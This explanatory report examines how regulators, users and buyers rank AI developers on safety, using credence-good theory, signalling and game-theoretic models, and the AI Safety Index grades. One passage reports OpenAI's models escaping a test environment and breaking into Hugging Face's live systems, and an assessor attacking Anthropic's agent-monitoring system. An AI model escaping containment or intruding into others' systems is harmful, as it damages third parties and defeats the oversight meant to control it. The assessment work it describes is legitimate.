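# How regulators, users and buyers rank AI developers on safety, and whether their stated criteria predict their choices

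## What is being ranked, and what it would mean for criteria to predict choices

A small number of companies train the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing share of office software. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have their own model families. These developers differ in how thoroughly they test their models, how well they protect them from theft and what they forbid customers to do with them. Research organisations grade developers on these practices, pollsters ask the public which developers it trusts, and officials and purchasing managers say they look for safety in a supplier. Officials also open investigations, purchasing managers sign contracts and members of the public install apps. How far these choices reflect a stated concern for safety is an empirical question, complicated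 by the fact that most of the people choosing can see very little of how safe a developer's models and practices are.

### Why a developer's safety is hard to see

The harms that worry people most are rare or have yet to happen. A developer that skimped on precautions against its model helping someone make a pathogen might go years without an accident, with a record that looks like a careful competitor's. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that waiting to count failures after release leaves both customers and the public exposed, especially if some failures are irreversible.

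Developers also run or report most of the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessors rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper calls for a new auditing industry, and several of its authors work for organisations that test models or underwrite AI risks, so they stand to benefit if current outside assessment looks inadequate.

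The first assessments by outsiders working inside AI companies suggest that the gap between developers' safety practices and what outsiders can see of them is nonetheless wide. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved. A customer would have learned nothing about Anthropic's monitoring or OpenAI's test environments by using Claude or ChatGPT.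 The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host more such assessments, which may eventually give outsiders more information.

A user's own experience is also a poor guide because it is limited to what that user asks for. Someone who has asked a chatbot for recipes every week for a year knows a fair amount about its recipes, but nothing about whether it would help a stranger plan a cyberattack or whether its maker could keep control of a more autonomous successor. People can even misjudge the quality of advice they receive directly. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 1,263 people made estimates with the help of an algorithm whose quality they could not verify. When the experimenters explained how the algorithm worked, participants got better at recognising its bias but made worse decisions. Showing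 them the correct answer after every round did help, but chatbot users cannot get that kind of feedback about loss of control.

In the earlier *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, the policy researcher who led the auditing paper, tried to specify what outsiders would need to know about a developer. They would need high confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one or let thieves take its technology. They would need to trust that its statements about the risks and uses of its technology are complete and accurate. They would also need to believe that it has no plan to harm others, and that any change of plan would show in time for a response. Much of the evidence would reveal trade secrets, private data or security arrangements. Brundage judged that no test before release had come close to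 meeting this standard.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good* by inspecting it before they pay. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as the example; in AI, the price of a monthly subscription is a search quality. Buyers learn the quality of an *experience good*, such as wine, by using it. A chatbot user, for example, can find out in a week's trial whether it drafts emails in a tone they like. Phillip Nelson drew the distinction between search and experience goods in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the *credence good*, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. One such quality in AI is whether a developer protects its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,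 well enough to keep a hostile government from copying them.

One AI subscription combines all of these, so the labels fit individual features better than whole products. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, classifies price, speed and interface as visible, and reliability and the eventual consequences of errors as only partly visible, even after use. For example, a program may fail only in unusual cases, and a wrong legal recommendation may still persuade a layperson.

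Economists use "credence good" in two ways, and only the second suits AI developers' safety well. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car owner who does not know which repair the car needs and has to rely on the mechanic's word. In the second usage, which Dulleck and colleagues also describe, the buyer knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it, as with organic food or dolphin-safe tuna. Similarly, a company may want a model whose developer tested it for dangerous abilities before release, but the model's answers can be identical whether or not the developer did so. Much of the harm from an unsafe model also falls on others, as it does when tuna fishing kills dolphins, so even a buyer who could tell the difference might not pay for it.

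### The things people call safety

People also disagree about what the hidden quality is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus even among researchers. They argue that AI safety covers any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but observe that many in the field speak as if it covered only catastrophes from future systems, with privacy, bias and misinformation at the margin. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes another split, between people who take safety to mean preventing accidents and those who take it to mean alignment, or steering AI systems towards human goals.

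Outside research the word stretches further. At least five meanings matter for how people judge developers:

- **Data security.** A company's information officer wants to know that customer records and trade secrets will not leak. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats security as a separate field from safety, but a buyer filling in a questionnaire may well not.
- **Reliable answers.** For a lawyer or a nurse, a safe model is one that does not make things up. Safety engineers object to this usage. As *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) puts the case, reliability belongs to a component, while safety belongs to the whole system around it. An unreliable weather model need not endanger a flight if the procedures around it catch its errors, and reliable parts can still combine into an accident.
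- **Protection of children.** Parents and many politicians think first of sexual content, self-harm and emotional dependence.
- **Limits on military use.** Campaigners may count a ban on autonomous weapons in a developer's favour. In defence, however, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the word to dependable performance, which includes robustness and availability. A ministry that thinks this way could hold the same ban against the developer, because a supplier that may refuse a mission is a less available one.
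- **Prevention of catastrophe.** This covers engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems.

Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, show how much hangs on the choice. Suppose that everybody agrees on the facts and gives them these marks out of five:

| Meaning of "safety" | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | 3 |
| Reliable answers | 4 | 3 |
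| Protection of children | 4 | 2 |
| Limits on military use | 1 | 5 |
| Prevention of catastrophe | 2 | 5 |

A bank worried about its customers' records ranks Alder first, while a biologist worried about pandemics ranks Birch first. Adding up all five rows puts Birch ahead by 18 to 16, but an assessor who leaves out the military row, thinking it isn't part of safety, puts Alder ahead by 15 to 13. The defence ministry reverses the military scores, so that 1 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 1, and puts Alder ahead by 20 to 14. A poll and a scorecard such as the AI Safety Index can therefore disagree about who is safest without either being wrong.

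### Who chooses, and what their choices can reveal

The people who rank developers face different decisions. A regulator decides whom to investigate, fine or order to change a product. It picks the developer it thinks worst, and can act only within its legal powers. A data-protection authority, for example, can pursue a leak of personal records but perhaps not a weak plan against catastrophe. Government buyers decide which suppliers to approve and for which tasks, often under political instruction. Companies decide which models to license and how much to spend on each, and many turn first to what their cloud provider already sells. Users decide which app to install, whether to pay for it and whether to stop using it.

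Regulators, users and buyers all work from much the same limited evidence. Brundage and colleagues write that people choosing an AI system typically combine the developer's own assessments with those of third parties. The developer has a conflict of interest, and third parties, who may not have one, often lack the developer's access to the system.

Economists call what people say they value, or say they would choose, their *stated preference*. *Revealed preference* is what their choices imply they value. Polls, interviews and policy documents are evidence of stated preference, while contracts, downloads and enforcement actions are evidence of revealed preference. The two can differ even when no one is lying. People may overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake, or they may sincerely care about safety but care more about price.

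Revealed preference has its own weakness, though. Inferring from a purchase that the buyer gives little weight to safety assumes that the buyer could tell which product was safer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that consumers who cannot assess how risky a system is cannot adjust what they are willing to pay for it. A firm that buys from the less careful developer may be indifferent to safety or badly informed, and the purchase alone does not show which.

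### From criterion to choice

A claim that safety guides somebody's choices can be broken into four steps.

1. **Criterion.** The person or body says what it looks for: "we choose suppliers that protect our data."
2. **Ranking.** It, or someone on its behalf, puts the developers in order by that criterion.
3. **Predicted choice.** The ranking, together with the options on offer, implies a choice. For a buyer this is the highest-ranked developer it can get; for a regulator, the lowest-ranked one within its reach.
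4. **Actual choice.** Someone checks what the person or body then did.

The connection between stated criteria and choices can fail at any step. A respondent may name safety as a criterion but then rank developers by which names she knows, or by a general liking for a company that influences her answer about its safety (a halo effect). A chief executive may overrule a purchasing department's careful ranking.

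A match at the fourth step is still not enough, because many choices are easy to guess without knowing anything about safety. People tend to choose products that work well, cost little, have a familiar name and are available where they already are. A safety criterion *predicts* only if it improves on the guess that these other things allow. For buyers, a simple version is to give each developer a score:

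appeal = a × capability − b × price + c × familiarity + d × availability + s × safety rank (with a higher number for a safer developer)

The analyst estimates the weights from past choices, then checks whether *s* is above zero and whether it is larger among buyers who say that safety matters to them. For governments, the formula needs a further term for politics. Suppose the analyst uses the first four terms to predict the choices of 200 companies that were set aside for checking, and gets 140 right. If adding safety raises that figure to 142, stated concern for safety adds almost nothing to the prediction, whereas a rise to 160 would be a substantial improvement.

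The greatest obstacle to such an estimate is that the safest developer can also be the most capable. If three developers rank in the same order on safety and capability, and have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of sales, those shares could arise whether every buyer chose on safety or none considered it. More sales figures of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases. Such overlap is likely because a rich developer can hire the best people to work on both, and because fewer wrong answers count as better capability and, for many buyers, as better safety.

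Better evidence comes from cases in which safety and capability don't move together. A developer may be careful but behind on capability, or a scandal may change what people believe about a company's conduct while its product stays the same. Researchers can also offer people hypothetical products that differ only in safety, but this again measures stated preferences rather than actual choices.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

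Comparing a ranking by safety with a ranking by sales calls for a number. A *rank correlation* runs from −1, when one order is the exact reverse of the other, to +1, when they are identical. The version called *Kendall's tau* works by counting pairs. For every pair of developers, one asks whether the two rankings agree on which comes first:

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) ÷ all pairs

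Here are invented rankings for five developers:

| Developer | Safety | Sales | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Five developers make ten pairs. The safety and sales columns rank three pairs in opposite orders (A and B, C and E, and D and E) and the other seven in the same order. So tau is (7 − 3) ÷ 10, or 0.4, which looks like a moderate tendency for safer developers to sell more.

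A tau of 0.4 across five developers is too weak to rely on. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways, and 29 of those agree with the safety ranking at least this well, so a random sales ranking would score 0.4 or better about 24 per cent of the time. That chance falls below 5 per cent only if the two rankings disagree on at most one pair of developers. Tau also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between developers, and it gives a swap at the bottom the same weight as a swap at the top, although a buyer who wants one supplier cares mainly about the top.

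Then there is the capability column. Its tau with sales is 0.8 and its tau with safety is 0.6. A standard formula, the partial rank correlation, removes the part of the link between safety and sales that capability can account for:

(0.4 − 0.6 × 0.8) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = −0.08 ÷ 0.48 ≈ −0.17

The positive link is gone, and the remaining one is slightly negative. In this invented market, the safer developers sold more because they also tended to have better models, and knowing how much a buyer claimed to care about safety would not have helped predict what the buyer chose.

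## What theory expects when buyers cannot observe safety

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gave economists their standard account of trade in goods of hidden quality. In his example, the owner of a second-hand car knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. AI customers who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one are in a similar position.

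### A lemons market with numbers

Suppose that a safe AI system is worth 100 a year to a customer, while an unsafe one leaves the customer 300 worse off on average, perhaps through leaked data. Serving a customer costs a safe developer 60, because it pays for testing and security, and an unsafe developer 20. Customers know the share *q* of systems that are unsafe, but not which ones they are. There is therefore one price, and the most a customer will pay is

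100 × (1 − q) − 300 × q = 100 − 400q

| Share of unsafe systems | Highest price | Safe developer's profit per customer | Unsafe developer's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| 5% | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 15% | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| 25% | 0 | −60 | −20 |

Safe developers cannot recover their costs when more than 10 per cent of systems are unsafe, and customers stop buying when 25 per cent are. If safe developers close, or cut their safety spending to survive, every remaining system is unsafe and nobody buys. A market can therefore collapse even if 85 per cent of its systems start out safe. Both limits fall when the customer's loss is larger. If an unsafe system costs the customer 900 instead of 300, safe developers cannot recover their costs above 4 per cent, and customers stop buying at 10 per cent.

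The collapse depends on customers bearing the harm. If an unsafe system harms only strangers, customers get 100 from either kind and will keep buying however many systems are unsafe. An unsafe developer can charge 59, which a safe one with costs of 60 cannot match. The market therefore survives, but it sells unsafe systems. The collapse also depends on customers knowing *q*. If half of all systems are unsafe but customers believe that only 5 per cent are, they will pay 80 and unsafe developers will profit.

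AI also differs from used cars in that developers decide how much to spend on safety, while a used car's quality is fixed before it goes on sale. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat hidden quality in AI as an investment problem, in which too few developers build the better product because too few buyers reward it.

### Signals that a careless developer would not send

A careful developer can try to set itself apart by doing something that a careless one would find too expensive. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI and describes four ways a signal can be costly. A developer can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, if it would face consequences for breaking it. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building a large testing facility.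 It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification of its systems. Or it can take on reducible costs, which come up front but can be offset by its later conduct. CSET's example of these is investment in more interpretable models.

The lemons example shows how hard this requirement is to meet. Suppose customers pay 100 to any developer that sends the signal and nothing to the rest. Before paying for the signal, a safe developer earns 40 per customer and an unsafe one earns 80. The signal separates them only if it costs the safe developer less than 40 and the unsafe one more than 80. A testing facility that costs either of them 30 fails, because the unsafe developer builds one too and still earns 50. A more expensive facility doesn't help, because the safe developer's earnings reach zero first. Sunk costs therefore work only if they are higher for unsafe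 developers, for example because the facility comes with outside inspectors who would find the problems.

A public safety commitment costs an honest developer little, and it costs a dishonest one only if the developer is caught. Suppose exposure would cost an unsafe developer 200 per customer and the chance of exposure is 30 per cent. The expected cost is then 60, which is less than the 80 per customer the developer gains from the promise, so it makes the promise too. Buyers can use the promise to tell safe developers from unsafe ones only if the chance of exposure is above 40 per cent.

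Anthropic's pledge to pause development was a commitment of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require, the company promised to stop if it lacked adequate ones. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that pauses loses the most ground when competitors are close, so the new condition removes the promise in the cases where it would have been hardest to keep and where outsiders would have learned the most from seeing it kept.

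Anthropic presumably expected breaking its pledge to harm the company less than keeping it would, or had come to think that pausing alone would make nobody safer. Outsiders cannot tell which. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, accuses Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. But Khlaaf also thinks that Anthropic's policies had always fallen short, and a company loses little by disappointing people who never believed it. Breaking the pledge would do real damage only if customers, employees or officials who had believed it acted on its removal.

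Their reaction is hard to isolate. Savine's blog post *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* (2026) dates the policy change to three days before Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department became public. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. Within a few days, the company withdrew one commitment and accepted a heavy penalty for keeping another. Any change in its sales that spring would combine reactions to both decisions.

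A later episode shows how uncertain the cost of a signal can be, even when a developer appears to give up revenue. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* (2026), Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but released the model only to selected technology partners because of its abilities in cyberattack. Gary Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply afterwards, and that the company put Mythos on general sale, with added guardrails, about two months later. If withholding a model raises a company's value, a careless developer would do it too, and buyers could not use it to tell careful developers from careless ones. However, investors may have been paying for the abilities that the announcement revealed, so withholding the model could still have cost Anthropic money. Marcus,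 a long-standing critic of the industry, offers no way to tell which explanation is right. The case illustrates CSET's warning that companies may count the costs of signalling differently from governments.

### Certificates that few buyers can read

With an outside certificate, buyers would not need to interpret a developer's promises. Zhang and colleagues study what happens when certificates are always true but only some users understand them.

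Their model has two firms. Each first decides whether to build an ordinary AI system or a more reliable one, which costs more and runs more slowly. A firm that builds the reliable system can then pay for certification before both firms set prices. Users who understand the certificate take the extra reliability into account when they choose. The others notice only that the system is slower, although they would also benefit from its fewer errors. Users also differ in how attached they are to one firm's product, so a small advantage doesn't win the whole market.

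In an invented example, the extra reliability is worth 20 to each user, the delay reduces that benefit by 2, and the reliable system costs the firm 4 more per user to run. For simplicity, the example fixes the share of users who understand the certificate at λ, although in the full model this share rises with spending on certification. The average user then sees an advantage of 20λ − 2. The reliable system is worth its extra running cost to the firm only if this advantage exceeds 4, so λ has to be above 30 per cent. With a moderate degree of attachment (*t* = 10 in the model), the first firm to invest earns an extra profit of (24 + 20λ)² ÷ 180 − 5, before it pays for development.

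| Share who understand the certificate | Extra profit for the firm | Extra benefit to users and firms together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 3.9 | 9.1 |
| 100% | 5.8 | 9.7 |

Now suppose development costs 4 per user in the market. In every row of the table, users and firms together would gain from having one reliable system, but a firm profits from building it only if at least 81 per cent of users can read the certificate. Below that share, both firms sell the ordinary system. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

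Older theory gives more reason for optimism. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that buyers will assume the worst of a seller who discloses nothing, which pushes every seller but the worst to disclose. The argument holds only if buyers understand what a disclosure would have contained, and most chatbot users could not say what a missing report on tests for biological weapons risks should have covered.

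Legal liability works even if users lack this understanding. If the law made the ordinary system cost its maker 4 more per user in damages, the share of users who need to read the certificate would fall from 81 to 61 per cent. A minimum standard would not depend on users at all, but it would ban cheap systems that are good enough for low-stakes work. These results are about reliability, which Zhang and colleagues describe as close but not identical to safety. The outlook is worse for harms to people other than the user.

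### Users who rely on regulators

Users who cannot judge AI developers may still be able to judge the regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility with evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people copy strategies that have earned others more, rather than calculating the best one.

In each encounter a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. In the version with cheap regulation, a safe system is worth 4 to the user. An unsafe one is worth 4ε, where ε is below 1 and is negative if the system does net harm. The developer earns 4 from each adoption, and the regulator receives 4 in funding. Safety costs the developer 0.5 and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer imposes a penalty of 1.5 and spends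 another 0.5 doing so. When the user adopts, the payoffs are:

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

When the user stays away, nobody earns anything, and a safe developer or an enforcing regulator still loses 0.5.

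In every case, the regulator does better by not enforcing, so enforcement eventually stops. Developers then earn 4 from unsafe systems and 3.5 from safe ones, so they eventually stop building safe ones. Raising the penalty has no effect because no one imposes it. Users keep adopting unsafe systems if ε is positive and stop adopting any system if it is negative. The lemons example has the same two outcomes, and its case of harm to strangers corresponds to a positive ε.

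Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps only for a while. When ε is positive, the model can cycle indefinitely. Regulators enforce the rules to earn the reward, and developers become safe. Regulators then have no unsafe developers left to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe systems return.

Outcomes improve if trust is conditional, meaning that users adopt only when the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that does not enforce then gets 0, while one that enforces gets 3.5 if the developer is safe. Enforcement therefore spreads, and a developer facing an enforcing regulator earns 3.5 from a safe system and 2.5 from an unsafe one. Alalawi and colleagues find that safe development, enforcement and adoption can then persist, even if unsafe systems do more harm than good. Conditional trust no longer helps when enforcement costs 5, which is more than the regulator's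 funding. Regulators then stop enforcing, and users who rely on the regulator's reputation go without even the systems that would have benefited them.

The result depends on every user knowing each regulator's true record before deciding. This is a demanding assumption, since few people could name the body that supervises their chatbot. The result also depends on regulators losing money when users stay away, an incentive that a public authority with a fixed budget doesn't have. Finally, users in the model can only accept or reject the one developer they meet, so the theory covers whether people use AI but not which company they pick.

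### Where reputations come from

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators, who tell users whether to adopt. A commentator can pay to investigate, and is then always right, or can guess, and is wrong with a certain probability. Correct advice earns a reputational benefit and wrong advice brings a reputational loss. Investigating therefore pays only if

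chance that a guess is wrong × (benefit of being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating

If guesses are wrong half the time and a wrong guess causes a loss of 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive benefit, but one that costs 5 is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds 9.

When commentators investigate developers and report accurately, unsafe developers find no users. Developers then build safe systems even if regulators do nothing, which is why Balabanova and colleagues call such reporting a form of "soft" regulation. When commentators investigate regulators instead, safety still depends on enforcement. In either case, commentators stop investigating if the rewards for accuracy are low, and unsafe development increases.

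The payoffs in this model also show how accurate a regulator's reputation must be to make enforcement worthwhile. Suppose users learn the truth about a regulator with probability *a*. Facing a safe developer, a regulator earns 4a − 0.5 by enforcing and 4(1 − a) by not enforcing, so it does better by enforcing if *a* is above 56 per cent. If enforcement costs 3 instead of 0.5, *a* has to be above 87.5 per cent. The more enforcement costs, the better informed users have to be, and supervising the most advanced models is likely to be expensive.

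Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. As the theory predicted, the simulated commentators investigated when the benefit was high enough. But the simulated regulators mostly failed to enforce even when commentators were watching them, which the theory did not predict. Language models' behavior in a game described in a prompt is weak evidence about how journalists or officials behave. The work came from a workshop that received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The institute publishes the AI Safety Index, so it has an interest in the finding that outside scrutiny can replace regulation.

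### Trusting and checking

The same research network later replaced the single decision to adopt with a long relationship. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often. Users meet the same developer over many rounds, ten in the main example, and follow one of five strategies:

- always adopt, without checking;
- never adopt;
- adopt at first, check every round and stop when the system proves unsafe;
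- check every round until the system has been safe three times running, then check only a quarter of the time;
- check every round until it has been unsafe three times running, then stay away and check only a quarter of the time.

The developer earns 4 per round from each user who adopts its system, and it pays 0.5 per round if it makes the system safe. With a weak penalty of 0.1 for unsafe systems, it earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks if its system is unsafe, and 3.5 if it is safe. A user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after the first round, which cuts the developer's average to 0.39 per round. If every user follows one of these two patterns, the developer earns more by being safe once about 11 per cent of users check, so a small group of vigilant users can protect everyone else.

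But checking reduces the payoff of the users who do it. With a safe developer, a user who never checks gets 4 per round and one who checks every time gets 4 minus a deduction for checking, so users have a reason to stop. In the simulations, safe development persists when the deduction is small. When it is 0.5, safe development rises and falls in cycles, as users stop checking, developers become unsafe and users start checking again. When it is 1, users stop checking, developers become unsafe and adoption collapses. Safe development can survive larger deductions if simulated users learn by trial and error and experiment often. With a deduction of 2, 56 per cent of developers are still safe.

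Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that nearly everybody adopts, and safe systems that nearly everybody adopts. The safe outcome is stable when the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the cost of making it safe. These results assume that checking a system reveals whether it is safe. An ordinary user effectively cannot check credence qualities, such as the security of a model's weights, so only a strong penalty or accurate outside reporting can support the safe outcome. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out cases in which some incidents stay hidden.

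### Predictions that observation can test

These models disagree about remedies, but each implies something about behaviour that polls, contracts or usage figures could contradict.

1. Where customers expect to suffer the harm themselves, those who distrust a developer should avoid it. Widespread use by people who say they distrust the developer would suggest that they expect the harm to fall on others, or that they value the product enough to accept the risk.
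2. A withdrawn pledge should cost a developer some of the customers who knew about it, compared with a similar developer that changed nothing. If those customers stay, the pledge was cheap to break and gave little information in the first place.
3. Buyers who can read technical evidence, such as large companies with security staff, should give it more weight than individual users do. Putting the same evidence into a form that anyone can understand should narrow the difference.
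4. If trust in AI is conditional on regulation, people with a good opinion of regulators should adopt AI more readily than similar people without one, and adoption should fall when a regulator loses its reputation.
5. News of misconduct should move users most when they can confirm it cheaply and have a comparable product to switch to. Their vigilance should fade in quiet periods, so the same revelation should have a smaller effect once the first wave of attention has passed.

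## How expert scorecards grade developers

Several of the models above depend on someone investigating developers and publishing the results. Scorecards are an attempt to do this regularly, in a form that takes a minute to read. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives nine developers American school-style letter grades. The institute is a campaign group, so it has an interest in how the industry's conduct looks.

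### From documents to a letter

The institute's staff chose the companies mainly by how well their models had done on Arena, a public leaderboard. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and they kept DeepSeek although it had no model in the top ten at the time. They collected company reports, policies, research papers, test results and news coverage up to 3 June. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters that rarely become public, such as its whistleblowing rules and its financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

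The staff sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside review of those tests and rewards for people who report flaws.
- **Current harms** (9) covers results on four public safety benchmarks, safeguards such as watermarking, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4) covers a company's published rules for identifying and limiting severe risks.
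- **Existential safety** (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4) covers legal structure and the protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10) covers what a company publishes, which voluntary codes it has joined and how it deals with legislators.

Seven academics and policy specialists graded the companies, each in the domains they knew. They gave every company one letter per domain and decided how much weight each indicator should get. The institute turned the letters into numbers (A is 4.0, A− is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. If three reviewers gave a B−, a C+ and a C, for example, the domain would score (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 2.33. A company gets a letter only when its score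 reaches that letter's value, so 2.33 is a C+ but OpenAI's overall 2.28 is a C. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely the reviewers agreed.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
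| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

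The reviewers explained why even the leaders did badly. None of the nine developers had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that it had used its model widely inside the company for some time before outside testing finished. Five developers have published safety frameworks, but these rarely contain numerical thresholds. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. xAI failed on current harms because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children.

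### Whether the weights decide the order

Weighting the six domains equally is a choice that somebody worried mainly about present-day harm would not make. The published letter grades allow a rough test of how the weights affect the ranking. The table below ranks the developers with equal weights, then with one domain counting for half the score and the other five for 10 per cent each.

| Place | Equal weights | Current harms counts for half | Risk assessment counts for half |
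|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 2 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| 4 | Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Meta |
| 5 | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | xAI |
| 6 | Z.ai | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
| 7 | xAI | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
| 8 | DeepSeek | xAI | DeepSeek |
| 9 | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral |

Google DeepMind stays in the top three under any weighting, because its letter grade is higher than that of every company below it in all six domains. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic, but only with an extreme weighting. The institute puts OpenAI ahead only in risk assessment, where both companies have a C+. That grade covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, so OpenAI's lead there is less than 0.4. Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38 amounts to 2.28 points across six domains, so its combined lead in the other five is 2.28 plus OpenAI's lead in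 risk assessment. If those five shared the remaining weight equally, risk assessment would have to count for at least 57 per cent of the total for OpenAI to come first.

The order below the top three is much less secure. Alibaba Cloud passes Meta once current harms makes up about 39 per cent of the overall score. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 in the published scores but falls behind it when the scores are recalculated from the letter grades, which drop the decimals. Giving existential safety half the weight leaves the order the same as under equal weights, because the six lowest companies all have an F in that category. Readers can therefore rely on the gap between the first three companies and the rest, but not on the ranking of Meta and Alibaba Cloud, to choose a safer supplier.

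### Movements since the first edition

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* in November 2024. Anthropic ranked first of six companies with a C, and Meta ranked last with an F. The main change at the top in the second edition, published in July 2025, was that Google DeepMind fell behind OpenAI, as Hardin (2025) announced for the institute in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have ranked in that order since. The third edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), published in December 2025, is the best baseline for the latest grades.

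| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | July only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
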